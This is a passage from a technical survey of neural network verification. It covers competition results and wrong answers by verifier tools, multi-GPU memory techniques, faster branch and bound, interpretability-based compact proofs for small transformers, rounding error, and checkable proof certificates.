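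Parameter count is also a poor guide to how hard the lattice networks are to verify. They have up to 67 million parameters, but many are zero, and the networks have only two inputs, so the verifier has little space to search.

One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, while the next best tool reported 123. The filter had removed nearly all queries with known counterexamples, so a false proof would almost certainly go unnoticed, and the proposers warn that the set may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT also gave 10 wrong answers on other sets, so 123 is the more reliable figure.

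### Memory and the number of cases

Modern verifiers run on graphics cards, and large networks can exhaust the cards' memory. A single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons takes about 4 GB for the weights alone. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques from the training of large models to spread the memory load over two cards.

In tensor parallelism, each card stores half of the weights and half of the coefficients of the linear bounds, and does half of the multiplications. For the layer above, this cut peak memory from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB per card. However, the cards would need to exchange data constantly to compute good limits for ReLUs in the middle of the network, so Vorobyov and Ilyushin used intervals for those ReLUs instead. The bounds remained valid but became much looser with depth. On competition networks that recognise digits, the output bounds matched those from a single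 card for the smallest network, but differed by about 4 to 6 for a deeper one and by more than 700 for the deepest.

The second technique, fully sharded data parallelism, splits only the storage. Before processing a layer, each card collects that layer's weights from the other card, then deletes them afterwards. The arithmetic is the same as on one card, so the bounds are bitwise identical. On wide networks, peak memory fell by 34% to 39%.

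Neither figure applies to branch and bound, where the verifier stores a separate set of slopes for every case it processes at the same time. On a digit network with 1.5 MB of weights, Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured a peak of 212 MB with 512 cases at once and 1,537 MB with 4,096, or about 0.37 MB per additional case. Splitting the weights between two cards saved no memory. A small vision transformer with 0.3 MB of weights needed about 1 GB. They conclude that future work should divide the slopes between cards, and also the search tree if the aim is speed. They had only two cards, so the savings with more are unknown.

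A verifier can also reduce computation by examining fewer cases. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* that fixing another ReLU nearly always tightens the bound. Each path down the search tree therefore has a point where the bound becomes sufficient, and ordinary branch and bound approaches it one ReLU at a time. Their method fixes several ReLUs at once, in steps that double in size, then finds the turning point by binary search. A second version predicts the turning point from how fast the bound has been improving.

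On 500 queries about five image classifiers, this reduced the average time by 17% to 30%. If each additional unstable ReLU doubles the number of cases, a 30% saving offsets the added time from about half a ReLU. Such savings help in practice but hardly change the size of network that can be verified.

### Short proofs for small transformers

Understanding how a network works could also reduce the computation needed to verify it. Gross and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using 151 small transformers trained to output the largest number in a short list. They tried to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy over all possible lists.

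The simplest proof is to run the model on every possible list. This gives an exact result, but lists of four numbers with 64 possible values each require 64⁴ runs, or about 16.8 million. A shorter proof needs an explanation of the model, such as a claim that one part finds the largest number and another copies it to the output. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general scheme, in which a program takes the weights and the explanation and computes a worst-case bound on the model's accuracy. The explanation therefore acts much like a surrogate, and the program has to allow for everything in the weights that the explanation leaves out.

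Across the 151 models, shorter proofs gave looser bounds. Better explanations of the models improved this trade-off. The parts of the proofs that Gross and colleagues could not shorten seemed to correspond to parts of the model that nobody had explained. If that pattern holds generally, the difficulty of verifying a network depends less on its size than on how much of it has no simple description.

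Later work applied the method to transformers that do modular addition (which wraps around, as on a clock) and related operations from group theory. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), more detailed explanations again gave better bounds, and the main obstacle for larger models is that researchers write each proof by hand. The paper explores whether crosscoders could remove this obstacle by supplying the explanation automatically. A crosscoder is an auxiliary model that learns to describe a network's internal values as combinations of a few features. So far, the published proofs cover only toy tasks.

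### Wrong answers and rounding

A verifier's answers are unreliable if the program has bugs. In the main part of the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues counted 955 results from Agate that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, 94 from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum, 14 from SuperSimple, 10 from ACT, 2 from SobolBox and 1 each from CORA and α-β-CROWN. Agate's developer blames a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Of NeuralSAT's 94, 86 involve the sentence classifiers, so a single fault may have caused most of them.

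Vibecheck came second overall, with 3,108 queries solved and no wrong results. Its two developers had an AI model write the code over two months. This suggests that building a strong verifier now takes much less work, although having no wrong results in one competition does not prove the code is correct.

Most queries have no known answer, so a false proof can go unnoticed. Two sets of queries help catch such errors. The organisers know in advance the correct answers to the queries built from 3-SAT formulas. SoundnessBench contains planted counterexamples that ordinary attacks tend to miss. α-β-CROWN's one wrong result and NeuralSAT's other eight came from SoundnessBench.

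Rounding adds further uncertainty. In the worst case, adding 150,528 numbers one after another in 32-bit arithmetic produces an error of nearly 1% of the sum of their absolute values. The actual error is usually far smaller because individual rounding errors partly cancel, but a strict proof must allow for the worst case, which grows with the width of the network.

Earlier competitions tolerated small violations of a query's conditions, including those on the inputs, so two contradictory answers could both be correct. In the running example, f ≤ 2 holds on the unit square, but the point (1.0001, 1.0001), just outside it, has an output of 2.0002. If the rules accept inputs up to 0.0001 outside the square, this point counts as a counterexample to a true property. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must lie exactly within the region, and only the output gets a tolerance. The organisers acknowledge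 that this does not settle every case, because the reference program that evaluates the counterexamples also rounds.

### Proofs that another program can check

A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. For a property that holds, a verifier can record its reasoning for a small separate checker to confirm. In linear arithmetic, the record for each case is a list of multipliers. In the fidelity query of the running example, one case requires q > 0 and e > 0.25, where e = 0.25 − q/2. Adding half of the first inequality to the second gives e + q/2 > 0.25, which contradicts the equation, so the checker needs only the multipliers ½ and 1 for this case.

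The full proof contains such a list for every case in the search tree, so its length grows with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons. Recording a proof also slows the verifier, according to Elboher and colleagues, because it has to switch off some of its shortcuts that have no equivalent in the proof format.

One proposal is to shorten the proofs by using reduced networks. A fast verifier that doesn't record proofs first looks for a reduced network that is accurate enough. A slower verifier then records the proof on that smaller network, where fewer splits should be necessary. The interval check that links the two networks can use exact arithmetic, which removes rounding error but is slower.
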